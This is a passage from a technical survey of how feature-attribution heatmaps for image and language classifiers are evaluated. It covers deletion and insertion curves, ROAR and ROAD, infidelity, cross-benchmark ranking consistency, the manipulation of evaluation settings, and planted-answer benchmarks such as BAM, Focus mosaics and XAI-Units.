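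A diffusion model can fill a deleted region so that the result looks natural, but the filling can restore the evidence that the deletion was meant to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, the evaluator deletes it, and the diffusion model uses the rest of the picture to paint more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. If the evaluator deletes the dog instead, the diffusion model may fill the space with snow and strengthen the evidence for "husky".

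Whether a patch counts as blank also depends on the classifier. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compares two ResNet-50 classifiers that were trained differently. When grey patches covered much of the image, one lost confidence in the correct class and the other stayed confident, apparently because it had learned during training to ignore uniform patches.

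Picard and colleagues therefore propose a separate replacement image for each classifier. They optimise an image until the activations just before the classifier's final layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the outputs reflect only that layer's built-in constants. To keep the image from becoming arbitrary noise, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. This replacement balanced removing information and staying in distribution better than the standard ones did.

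The proposal solves only part of the problem. The optimised image as a whole produces almost no activation, but a fragment of it may not be equally neutral inside a photograph of a bird. Picard and colleagues also report no ranking of attribution methods under the new replacement, so they have not shown that it gives more trustworthy rankings.

### Retraining on the altered images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addressed the distribution problem by retraining the classifier instead of changing the replacement pixels. Its test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new classifier on the modified training images. Because this classifier has learned from such images, a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information.

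Deleting a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. After retraining on images with the same proportion of pixels deleted, its accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels thus contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

Under ROAR, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation identified informative pixels no better than random selection. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image, did far better than random selection on all three datasets.

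Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose the original classifier recognises birds by their beaks and ignores their wings. A classifier retrained on images without beaks can learn to use wings and stay accurate, so a faithful heatmap scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues reply that testing at several deletion levels exposes such redundancy, because accuracy falls sharply once the last useful feature is gone. But a faithful heatmap need not rank the wings highly, so accuracy may not fall sharply until very late. ROAR measures where the data contain information about the label rather than what a particular model uses, a distinction that also applies to income and rent in the lending example.

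Retraining also lets the new classifier learn from the shape of the deleted region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, and deleting the marked pixels leaves a grey hole on the same side. The new classifier can tell the side from the hole's position, so its accuracy does not fall.

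They express the problem using mutual information I, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the deleted pixels, and x′ the altered image:

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask itself, and the third is the class information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered image. If the removed region is plainly visible, the third term is zero and does not offset the class information leaked by the mask.

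Rong and colleagues therefore replace each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. They found that, with these replacements, skipping retraining did not significantly change the results. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), therefore evaluates the original classifier instead of a retrained one, and takes about 1% of the computing time that the test with retraining takes.

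ROAR and ROAD both still seem to give blurry heatmaps better scores. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's heatmaps raised its ROAR performance to about the level of two methods whose maps were already smooth. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this bias persists in both tests. This is probably because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so deleting a compact block destroys more of it than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. If so, blurring a heatmap can improve its score without making it more faithful.

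### Subtracting deletion from insertion

Blücher and colleagues looked for a score that would rank methods the same way under any replacement. They illustrate the problem with saliency, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. The table lists the methods from best to worst.

| Replacement | Deleting the most important first | Deleting the least important first |
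|---|---|---|
| Pixels from a random training image | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Switching the replacement has the same effect on the ranking as switching the order of deletion. Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two orders into the symmetric relevance gain, which is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. A more damaging replacement lowers both curves, and subtracting one area from the other cancels the shared part of the drop. The combined score ranked the methods consistently across 40 combinations of replacement, patch shape and other settings.

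Picard and colleagues tested the combined score on 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and found that the rankings still depended on the replacement. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues had tried only replacements that remove relatively little information. The two-input example points to a more basic limit, because subtraction removes damage that affects both curves equally, but here the replacement changes how much each input matters. With zeros, the order that starts with x₁ has an insertion area of 2.75 and a deletion area of 2.25, so it scores 0.5, and the opposite order scores −0.5. With (2.5, 0), the same two orders score −0.75 and 0.75, so their ranking reverses.

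The choice of replacement pixels also affected a more recent comparison of two closely matched methods. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) used insertion minus deletion to compare their new attribution method with an existing one, MambaLRP, on 1,000 photographs. When they filled deleted pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored significantly better on both classifiers they tested, by 0.28 and 0.09. When they used blur instead, the advantage mostly disappeared, although the heatmaps were the same. They could conclude only that MambaLIFT was not meaningfully worse on the smaller classifier, and that the two methods were practically equal on the larger one. Kakati and Puhan had named average colour as the main test in advance, so they did not pick the favourable replacement afterwards, but they would have reached a different conclusion if they had named blur.

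Kakati and Puhan's results also show how poorly the linear theory describes a real network. For a linear model, integrated gradients should do best when its starting image matches the replacement. On the smaller classifier, it scored only 0.42 when both were the average colour, but 2.54 when it started from random noise. Kakati and Puhan ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores, which the linear result does not assume, but they did this in both cases. So an evaluator can't predict from the formulas alone which method will score best with a given replacement.

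### Unequal deletion in language models

To test attributions for language models, researchers delete words instead of pixels, which can leave text that no one would write. An alternative called soft deletion randomly zeroes out word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. A word with an attribution score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept. If the model's output stays close to the original, the kept words were sufficient for the prediction.

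In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) noticed that this lets methods delete different amounts of text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18, so random scores had the higher sufficiency, 0.132 against 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random, with a sufficiency of 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

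Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. If two words have scores of 0.81 and 0.25, taking square roots gives 0.9 and 0.5, so 70% of the words are kept on average. They repeat this for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve. On average over five datasets, random scores then ranked last for sufficiency on both language models tested, and no method was clearly best.

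The correction works less well for comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the important words are removed. Random scores still beat three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but on one of them its lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the scores are several times larger than elsewhere. Its average over the other four datasets ranks fourth.

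### Training a method on its own test

Until recently, researchers designed attribution methods on other principles and used deletion and insertion only to evaluate them, but some new methods optimise the scores directly. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a network called AHA to produce heatmaps with a low area under the deletion curve and a high area under the insertion curve. Training needs a score that changes smoothly, but the order of the pixels changes in jumps, so they replace the step that sorts the pixels with a smooth approximation. AHA can also take a few extra optimisation steps on each new image.

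Møller and colleagues use the insertion area as a training goal in a different way. Their method, Ra-NEM, picks a random number k, keeps only the k features it ranks highest, and learns to keep the classifier's output close to the original. Their deletion curve removes the least important features first, unlike the usual test. If both curves used the same replacement, a good insertion score would guarantee a good deletion score, so the deletion score would add no information. They use different replacements, but readers still can't compare their deletion scores with those from other papers.

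Schinagl and colleagues compared AHA with other methods on a vision transformer, averaging the results over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. TIS measures the effect of removing groups of image patches. MDA searches for the best deletion and insertion order separately for each image. The last column shows the average percentage by which the output falls when they multiply the image by its heatmap to darken the regions marked as unimportant.

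| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop, % (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 |
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5 |

MDA beats integrated gradients on both scores it optimises, but its average drop is more than twice as large. This doesn't prove that MDA exploits the tests, because the average drop depends on the heatmap's brightness as well as the order of the pixels. AHA keeps its advantage over integrated gradients on the average drop, although TIS, which does not train on the scores, is still slightly better than either version of AHA.

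Schinagl and colleagues call deletion and insertion proxies for the quality of an explanation. They expected that optimising single pixels would teach AHA to exploit weaknesses of the particular classifier, so they trained it on square regions 8 to 32 pixels wide, varied the grid at random, and penalised isolated bright spots. These precautions are sensible, but they make the result depend on the designers' views of what a heatmap should look like as well as on the classifier's behaviour.

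A high score from such a method shows that it has found an order in which these replacements quickly destroy or restore the classifier's output. If that is what the user wants to know, optimising the score is the most direct way to find out. A high score is weaker evidence about which pixels the classifier relies on in an unaltered photograph, because training rewards any order that scores well, including one that exploits the classifier's reactions to strange images.

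Testing on new photographs doesn't remove this doubt, since the classifier may react to black patches in the same odd way in all of them. A more informative test would use a replacement not used in training, or a model whose important pixels are already known. Schinagl and colleagues took a step in this direction by also evaluating AHA with ROAD, where it again did well. But ROAD still deletes pixels in the order of the heatmap, so it shares many of the assumptions behind AHA's training.

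## Comparing attribution methods across many scores, models and datasets

A paper that introduces an attribution method usually ranks it against older ones using a few scores, models and datasets. Readers may assume that the ranking will hold for their own model and data. Between 2021 and 2024, several research groups tested this assumption by changing the score, the model or the dataset and checking whether the same methods still ranked highest.

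### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

The deletion test uses only the order of the pixels, while infidelity also uses the size of their attributions. The evaluator repeatedly subtracts a random change I from the input x and checks how well the attributions e predict the effect on the output f:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(e)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\beta\,I^{\top}e-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The term Iᵀe is a prediction that multiplies each input's change by its attribution and adds up the results. The constant β rescales this prediction to best fit the real changes, so methods with different scales are comparable. Lower infidelity is better.

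Infidelity and deletion can rank two attribution methods in opposite orders, even on the linear model from the previous section, f = x₁ + 2x₂ at (3, 1). Suppose the evaluator sets either x₁ or x₂ to zero, equally often. The output falls by 3 or 2, respectively. The gradient, (1, 2), predicts both falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0. Gradient times input, (3, 2), predicts falls of 9 and 2. Even after rescaling by the best factor, β = 0.36, its infidelity is 0.85. Yet gradient times input does better on the deletion test with zeros, because it ranks x₁ first and zeroing x₁ lowers the output more.

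Infidelity treats an attribution as an effect per unit of change, whereas gradient times input reports a total effect. Dividing the gradient times input attributions by the inputs would recover the gradient and reduce their infidelity to 0. Skipping this step penalises a whole family of methods for using different units from the metric.

Max-sensitivity measures how much a heatmap E can change when the input changes slightly:

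$$\mathrm{SENS}(x)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|E(x)-E(y)\|$$

Lower is again better, but this measures stability, not faithfulness. A method that produced the same heatmap for every photograph would get a perfect score of 0.

### Agreement across images

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, applied these two scores and a dozen others to eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. To find out whether a score ranks the methods consistently from image to image, they used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that normally measures agreement between human raters:

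$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Suppose one image ranks three methods 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2. D_o is the average squared difference between a method's two ranks, which is 2/3. D_e is the average squared difference between two ranks drawn at random from all six, which is 1.6. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/1.6, or 0.58.

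Most scores had a low alpha, so a comparison based on a handful of images is unreliable. A low alpha doesn't prove that a score is faulty, since different methods may be best for different images. A high alpha doesn't prove that a score is right either, because a score that always ranked the blurriest heatmap highest would have an alpha of 1. Impact coverage, one of the most consistent scores, pastes a patch designed to fool the classifier onto the photograph and checks whether the heatmap highlights it. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that this score favours coarse heatmaps, because a heatmap must highlight the entire patch to get the top score, even if the classifier reacted to only a few of the patch's pixels.

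They also report low correlations between most pairs of scores and conclude that the scores probably measure different properties. But they calculated each correlation over images, one method at a time, and then averaged over the methods. The result shows whether two scores agree on which images a method explains well, not whether they agree on which method is best.

This may explain the strong negative correlations they found between scores for deleting the most important pixels first and scores for deleting the least important first. If the classifier's output for a photograph stays high whichever pixels the evaluator deletes, every heatmap of that photograph will score badly on the first test, where the output should fall, and well on the second, where it should stay high.

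Their comparison of DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP is more direct evidence about rankings. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and DeepSHAP averages over several reference inputs, which takes more computation. On ImageNet photographs, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images under most scores. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP on a majority of images under almost every score. The digit tests used a small network and the photograph tests used a ResNet-18, so either the data or the model could explain the reversal.

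### Twenty-six test cases and Meta-Rank

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), Duan, Li and colleagues varied the model and the dataset separately. They ranked eight attribution methods in 26 test cases, each combining a dataset, a convolutional network and an order of deletion. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8.

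| What changed | Comparisons | Strongly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Most or least important pixels first | 9 | 0 |

If the best of eight methods drops to fifth place and the others keep their order, the correlation is 0.76, which is below the threshold for "strong". The table therefore shows that the rankings often changed enough to affect which method someone would choose, but not that they were unrelated. LRP, for example, was the worst method for one ImageNet network and did much better on two others.

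Rankings were far more stable within a single training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the rankings after 100 and 150 rounds of training were almost the same as after 200. This suggests that the differences between networks are not just random error, but the test is weak because a network changes little late in training.

To combine the 26 rankings, Duan and colleagues propose a score called Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods p and q, they find the share P of test cases in which p beats q. They then look for scores κ whose differences match the log-odds:

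$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If method p beats another method in 20 cases out of 26, its score should be higher by ln(20/6), or 1.2. Eight methods give 28 such equations, one for each pair, which generally can't all hold exactly, so the final scores fit them only approximately. Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution, an early method that passes signals backwards through the network, came last with −3.97. The gap between the top two is close to a tie, equivalent to one method winning about 15 cases out of 26.

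Meta-Rank makes it harder to draw a conclusion from one convenient test case. But if the best method depends on the network, the method that does best on average across other networks may not be the best for yours.

### LATEC

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the largest of these comparisons. It applied 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, using convolutional networks and transformers. The study produced 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores, with 50 scores for each combination of dataset, model, method and metric.

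Eleven of the 20 scores are meant to measure faithfulness. The table gives the ranks of five methods on photographs under five of these scores, and each method's average rank over all eleven. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many starting images. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image.

| Method | Pixel flipping | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Infidelity | Average of 11 |
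|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Gradient times input | 7 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 4 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 8.0 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 14.7 |

Pixel flipping and deletion are two versions of the same test, yet integrated gradients ranks tenth under one and first under the other. Across all 17 methods, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.75. The correlation is −0.18 between deletion and ROAD, the version that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels. Grad-CAM and other methods with smooth heatmaps do much better under ROAD, which fits the evidence that ROAD favours blurry heatmaps.

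Klein and colleagues also tested whether the scores agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. The faithfulness scores passed this test in 44% of cases on average, from all cases for expected gradients to none for occlusion. Each test used only eleven ranks, so some real agreement will have gone undetected.

The three complexity scores, which measure how concise a heatmap is, agreed in every case, but Klein and colleagues don't trust them. These scores treat each pixel separately, so they rate a few scattered dots as simpler than one compact region, although people would probably find the region easier to understand.

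Contrary to Duan and colleagues, Klein and colleagues found in LATEC that rankings usually carry over between datasets and architectures for the same kind of input, except for LRP and methods related to Grad-CAM. One possible reason is that LATEC includes methods, such as LIME, that did badly almost everywhere on photographs, which makes the rankings look stable. Duan and colleagues mostly compared gradient-based methods, which are more alike, so their rankings change more easily.

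The combined rankings are more similar than this disagreement suggests. Both studies tested six of the same methods, and gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT take the top three places in both, with gradient times input first. In LATEC, however, guided backpropagation is only about half a rank behind gradient times input. Both studies rely heavily on deleting pixels, so the agreement may partly reflect a shared bias.

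### Testing the scores themselves

If two scores disagree, one way to choose between them is to try both on pairs of explanations where the better one is already known. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define the diagnosticity of a score F as the probability that it picks the more faithful explanation of a pair:

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

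Here u ≻ v means u is more faithful than v, and u ≻_F v means F rates u higher. Since nobody knows the truth for an ordinary model, the study used attributions from standard methods as u and random numbers as v, assuming that u is nearly always more faithful. If that assumption is wrong for a share ε of the pairs, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most ε. The table gives averages over three text datasets for the language model BERT and for a small convolutional network.

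| Score | What it measures | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in output after removing the important words | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | Fall in output after keeping only the important words | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | Whether adding more important words raises the output more | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | Whether removing a more important word lowers the output more | 66.9% | 71.0% |
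| Fraction of tokens | Share of words to remove before the predicted label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Most informative token | Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last score's result is very low mainly because of ties. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually score 0, and Chan and colleagues count a tie as a failure. With half credit for ties, the result would be above 50% as long as the real method beat the random numbers more often than it lost to them.

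Even the best score rated random numbers above a real attribution about a quarter of the time. This is a serious weakness when judging a single explanation, but less so when averaging over hundreds of texts, where independent errors largely cancel out. Beating random numbers is also a weak test, because a score can pass it without being able to tell two good methods apart. A score may also do well partly because it resembles the methods being tested. For example, word omission rates each word by how much the output falls when that word is removed, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

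Image and video researchers use a similar check, which is whether a metric rates random heatmaps worse than real ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, found that the deletion metric failed this check on video classifiers because it rated random maps above Grad-CAM. Wang and Wang later found much the same on photographs. The insertion metric passed. On one dataset, random maps had an area under the insertion curve of 0.21, compared with 0.53 to 0.80 for the attribution methods.

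The scattering that helps random maps in the deletion test hurts them in the insertion test, because scattered fragments don't form a recognisable picture. Li and colleagues dropped the deletion test and used insertion to evaluate their own method, which achieved the 0.80. Their method produces smooth maps, and they note that smooth maps tend to score higher on insertion.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues added two dummy heatmaps to the random one: one that marks the edges in the photograph and one with a bright spot in the centre of every image. No faithfulness score consistently ranked all three dummies near the bottom across the models and datasets. One score ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another.

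The central spot is a less fair test than random noise. The spot ignores the model, but photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so it may cover the pixels that the classifier uses. Ranking it above a noisy gradient map could therefore be correct for a given photograph.

Under ROAR, Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, the gradient and integrated gradients did no better than random. Such a result can reflect a flaw in either the methods or the test. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues blame the test. Some methods give negative attributions to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest values first, so those with negative values remain, even when they show part of the object.

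A wing, for example, may get a negative attribution because it is stronger evidence for another bird species than for the predicted one, and the retrained classifier can then rely on it. When Cai and colleagues ranked the pixels of integrated gradients by absolute value instead, the method beat random deletion, with accuracy after retraining 6% lower. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad never produce negative values, which may explain why they did well under ROAR, but the reason could instead be that they average over noisy copies of the image.

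### Choosing settings to make a method win

Most faithfulness tests leave several settings to the evaluator. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) studied how far someone could exploit this freedom using only settings common in the literature. They varied the number of pixels deleted at each step (three options), what replaced those pixels (three options), and whether the attributions were normalised, giving 18 combinations. They then searched for the combination that most favoured a chosen method over two others. The methods included KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from altered copies of the image. On a set of chest X-rays, they were scored by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

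| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method wins under the settings chosen for it, though sometimes narrowly. On handwritten digits, the search found settings under which LRP won, but none under which KernelSHAP did. On small pictures of clothing and on ImageNet, the gradient won every time.

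The search probably understates the problem. On ImageNet, the gradient had the worst average rank across all combinations, so it must do worse than another method under some that the search did not select. The search maximised the gap between the chosen method's score and the sum of the other two, rather than looking for settings where the chosen method came first.

As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which averages each method's rank across all combinations. Over the four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, where lower is better. With the starting settings, the gradient had looked best on three of the four. The ranks varied so much between combinations that the difference between LRP and KernelSHAP means little.

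Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that this defence takes a lot of computation and that someone still has to decide which settings to include. A researcher could manipulate that list too, for instance by adding several variants of a favourable replacement. The average rank also depends on which other methods are compared. Wickstrøm and colleagues therefore also suggest a public database of standardised results.

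### Different properties or errors

Some of this disagreement arises because the scores measure different properties, as Gevaert and colleagues suggest. Max-sensitivity and deletion would disagree even if both worked perfectly, because a heatmap can be stable but wrong. Two faithfulness scores can also differ legitimately. Suppose a photograph shows two birds, either of which is enough for the classifier, and a heatmap highlights only one. The heatmap does well on sufficiency because keeping only that bird preserves the output, but it does badly on deletion because removing that bird also leaves the output unchanged.

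But this defence can't explain why integrated gradients ranks first under deletion and tenth under pixel flipping, or why the top-ranked method changes with the number of pixels deleted per step. Few evaluators choose a step size to match their question. The defence also doesn't justify a faithfulness score that is higher on average for random maps than for real ones, unless the real methods are no better than random.

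### What to report

Gevaert and colleagues recommend running a new comparison for each application instead of relying on published rankings. The evaluator first chooses a simple baseline, such as random maps or an edge detector, and selects scores, possibly after a pilot study of their consistency. The evaluator then discards any method whose heatmaps barely change when the network's weights are randomised, tests the remaining methods against the baseline, and compares the best ones in pairs, reporting how often each wins.

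The pilot study gives the evaluator another chance to pick favourable scores, so it should use different images from the main comparison, and the evaluator should fix the scores and settings before that comparison starts. Klein and colleagues suggest reporting how much a method's rank varies between scores as well as its average rank. Wickstrøm and colleagues would also publish the ranking for each dataset, because an average can hide the ranking on the dataset a reader cares about.

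The 2026 analysis by Cai and colleagues implies that papers should also state whether they ranked pixels by signed or absolute attributions. For retraining tests, Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of deleting them, so that a method gets credit for finding useful evidence even if it misses some. They also propose adjusting only the classifier's final layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the usual training time. This makes the test about 100 times faster and, because the earlier layers stay the same, keeps it closer to the original classifier.

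## Attribution benchmarks with planted answers

Dummy heatmaps can show that a score fails to reject an obviously bad explanation, but researchers need planted answers to choose between two reasonable heatmaps. They plant answers by pasting objects into photographs, tiling photographs into mosaics, generating data from a formula, or writing a network's weights by hand. Wang and colleagues applied the same idea when they used exemplars to test image generators. Compiled transformers, which are networks built from a known program, also provide planted answers.

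### Objects pasted into scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a benchmark made by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks at random positions into scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. It has 100,000 images, 1,000 for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. Yang and Kim trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene.

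The object should matter much more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, and Yang and Kim checked that it did. When they removed the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene classifier's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. The planted answer is therefore a comparison between the two models, and the benchmark doesn't provide a correct heatmap for either.

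Yang and Kim used three scores. Model contrast is the object's average attribution for the object classifier minus its average attribution for the scene classifier. Input dependence is the share of images in which, for the scene classifier, the pasted object gets less attribution than the scenery it covers. For input independence, they adjusted the pixels of a dog until pasting it into a scene hardly changed the model's outputs, then counted how often the attribution of that region changed by less than 10%.

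Grad-CAM did well on all three. The plain gradient did well on the last two but poorly on model contrast, where SmoothGrad beat it. These results are compatible because a method can rank the object below the scenery in most images and still show little difference between the two classifiers.

Another experiment shows why it was worth checking the models. Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers. They pasted dogs into every image of one scene class for the first classifier, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Removing the dog from bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in one to six classes, and by almost nothing when they appeared in seven or more. The data alone would suggest a gradual decline, because a dog identifies the scene by itself when it appears only in bamboo forests and becomes less informative with each added class,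 until it is uninformative when it appears in all ten.

### Photographs tiled into mosaics

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, wanted to avoid the strange images that deletion tests produce. They tiled four unaltered photographs into a two-by-two mosaic. Two show the target class, such as cats, and two show something else. The attribution method then has to explain the output for "cat". With R for the total positive attribution in a region, the score, called Focus, is the share that falls on the two cat photographs:

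$$\mathrm{Focus}=\frac{R(\text{cat}_1)+R(\text{cat}_2)}{R(\text{mosaic})}$$

A random heatmap scores about 0.5. The table gives the average Focus for the VGG-16 network, trained separately on three collections. Arias-Duart and colleagues did not run LIME on ImageNet because it is slow.

| Method | Dogs and cats | Museum artworks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.972 | 0.795 | – |
| LRP | 0.953 | 0.783 | 0.791 |
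| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.843 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.757 | 0.640 | 0.628 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.511 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.543 |

LIME beats Grad-CAM on dogs and cats but loses to it on artworks, and both gaps are larger than the sampling error. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are close to chance throughout.

The planted answer is correct only if the evidence for a class lies mainly in photographs of that class. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM's Focus for "peacock" was only 0.49, because the heatmap highlighted a round patch on an iguana's jowl that resembles the eyespots on peacock feathers. If the classifier treated the patch as an eyespot, the planted answer was wrong, because the heatmap had correctly located evidence for "peacock" in a photograph of an iguana. Arias-Duart and colleagues use such cases to find biases in models. That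 requires trusting the heatmap, so the same low score can't also count against the attribution method.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) describes a stricter version by Sukrut Rao and colleagues, in which each tile has its own output layers that receive no information from other tiles. When one tile's output is being explained, any attribution outside that tile is certainly an error, though the model is no longer an ordinary classifier.

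Fresz and colleagues kept the original mosaics and added scores that also use negative attributions, which should fall on the non-target photographs. No method did well on every score. LIME had the highest average Focus on ImageNet mosaics for ResNet-50, but only the fifth highest for VGG-11. They also note that a heatmap with a single bright pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score.

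A mosaic may also be a more unusual input for a model than the individual images in it. When Fresz and colleagues made mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, ResNet-50's top prediction was one of those two classes only 44.5% of the time. ImageNet has several similar cat classes, which probably explains some of the misses but perhaps not all.

### Networks written by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote the weights of small networks by hand, so they knew what each one computes. Each network has one simple behaviour to test, as in a software unit test. For example, a switch c cancels an input x in one network and changes the weight of x in another.

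Knowing the weights still doesn't settle how much each input contributed. Lee and colleagues produce the answer key by setting the inputs to zero one at a time and crediting each with the resulting change, so the key depends on the replacement value and the order of removal. Suppose the weight of x is 1 when c is 0 and 3 when c is 1. With x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues would remove x first, which lowers the output to 0, so x is credited with 6 and c with 0. Removing c first would lower the output to 2, so c would be credited with 4 and x with 2.

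The answer key for the cancelling network is computed by removing c first, then x. If c = 1 cancels x = 2, the output is 0. Removing c raises it to 2, so c gets −2, and then removing x returns it to 0, so x gets 2. Removing x first would leave the output at 0, as would then removing c, so both inputs would get 0. Each cell below gives the contribution of x, then that of c.

| Network | Answer key | Opposite order | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
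|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch changes the weight | 6, 0 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 |
| Switch cancels the input | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Shapley values always average the two orders. Integrated gradients wins the first test and loses the second, but the opposite orders would reverse these results. Lee and colleagues attribute the zeros in the second test to a known weakness of gradient methods, which lose the signal when a unit is switched off. That explains the zeros, but zero is also a defensible answer to how much removing x changes the output.

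They also trained ordinary networks on the same data and scored them against the same answer keys. The table gives the average squared error, where lower is better.

| Method | Cancelling, hand-written | Cancelling, trained | Changed weight, hand-written | Changed weight, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
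| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
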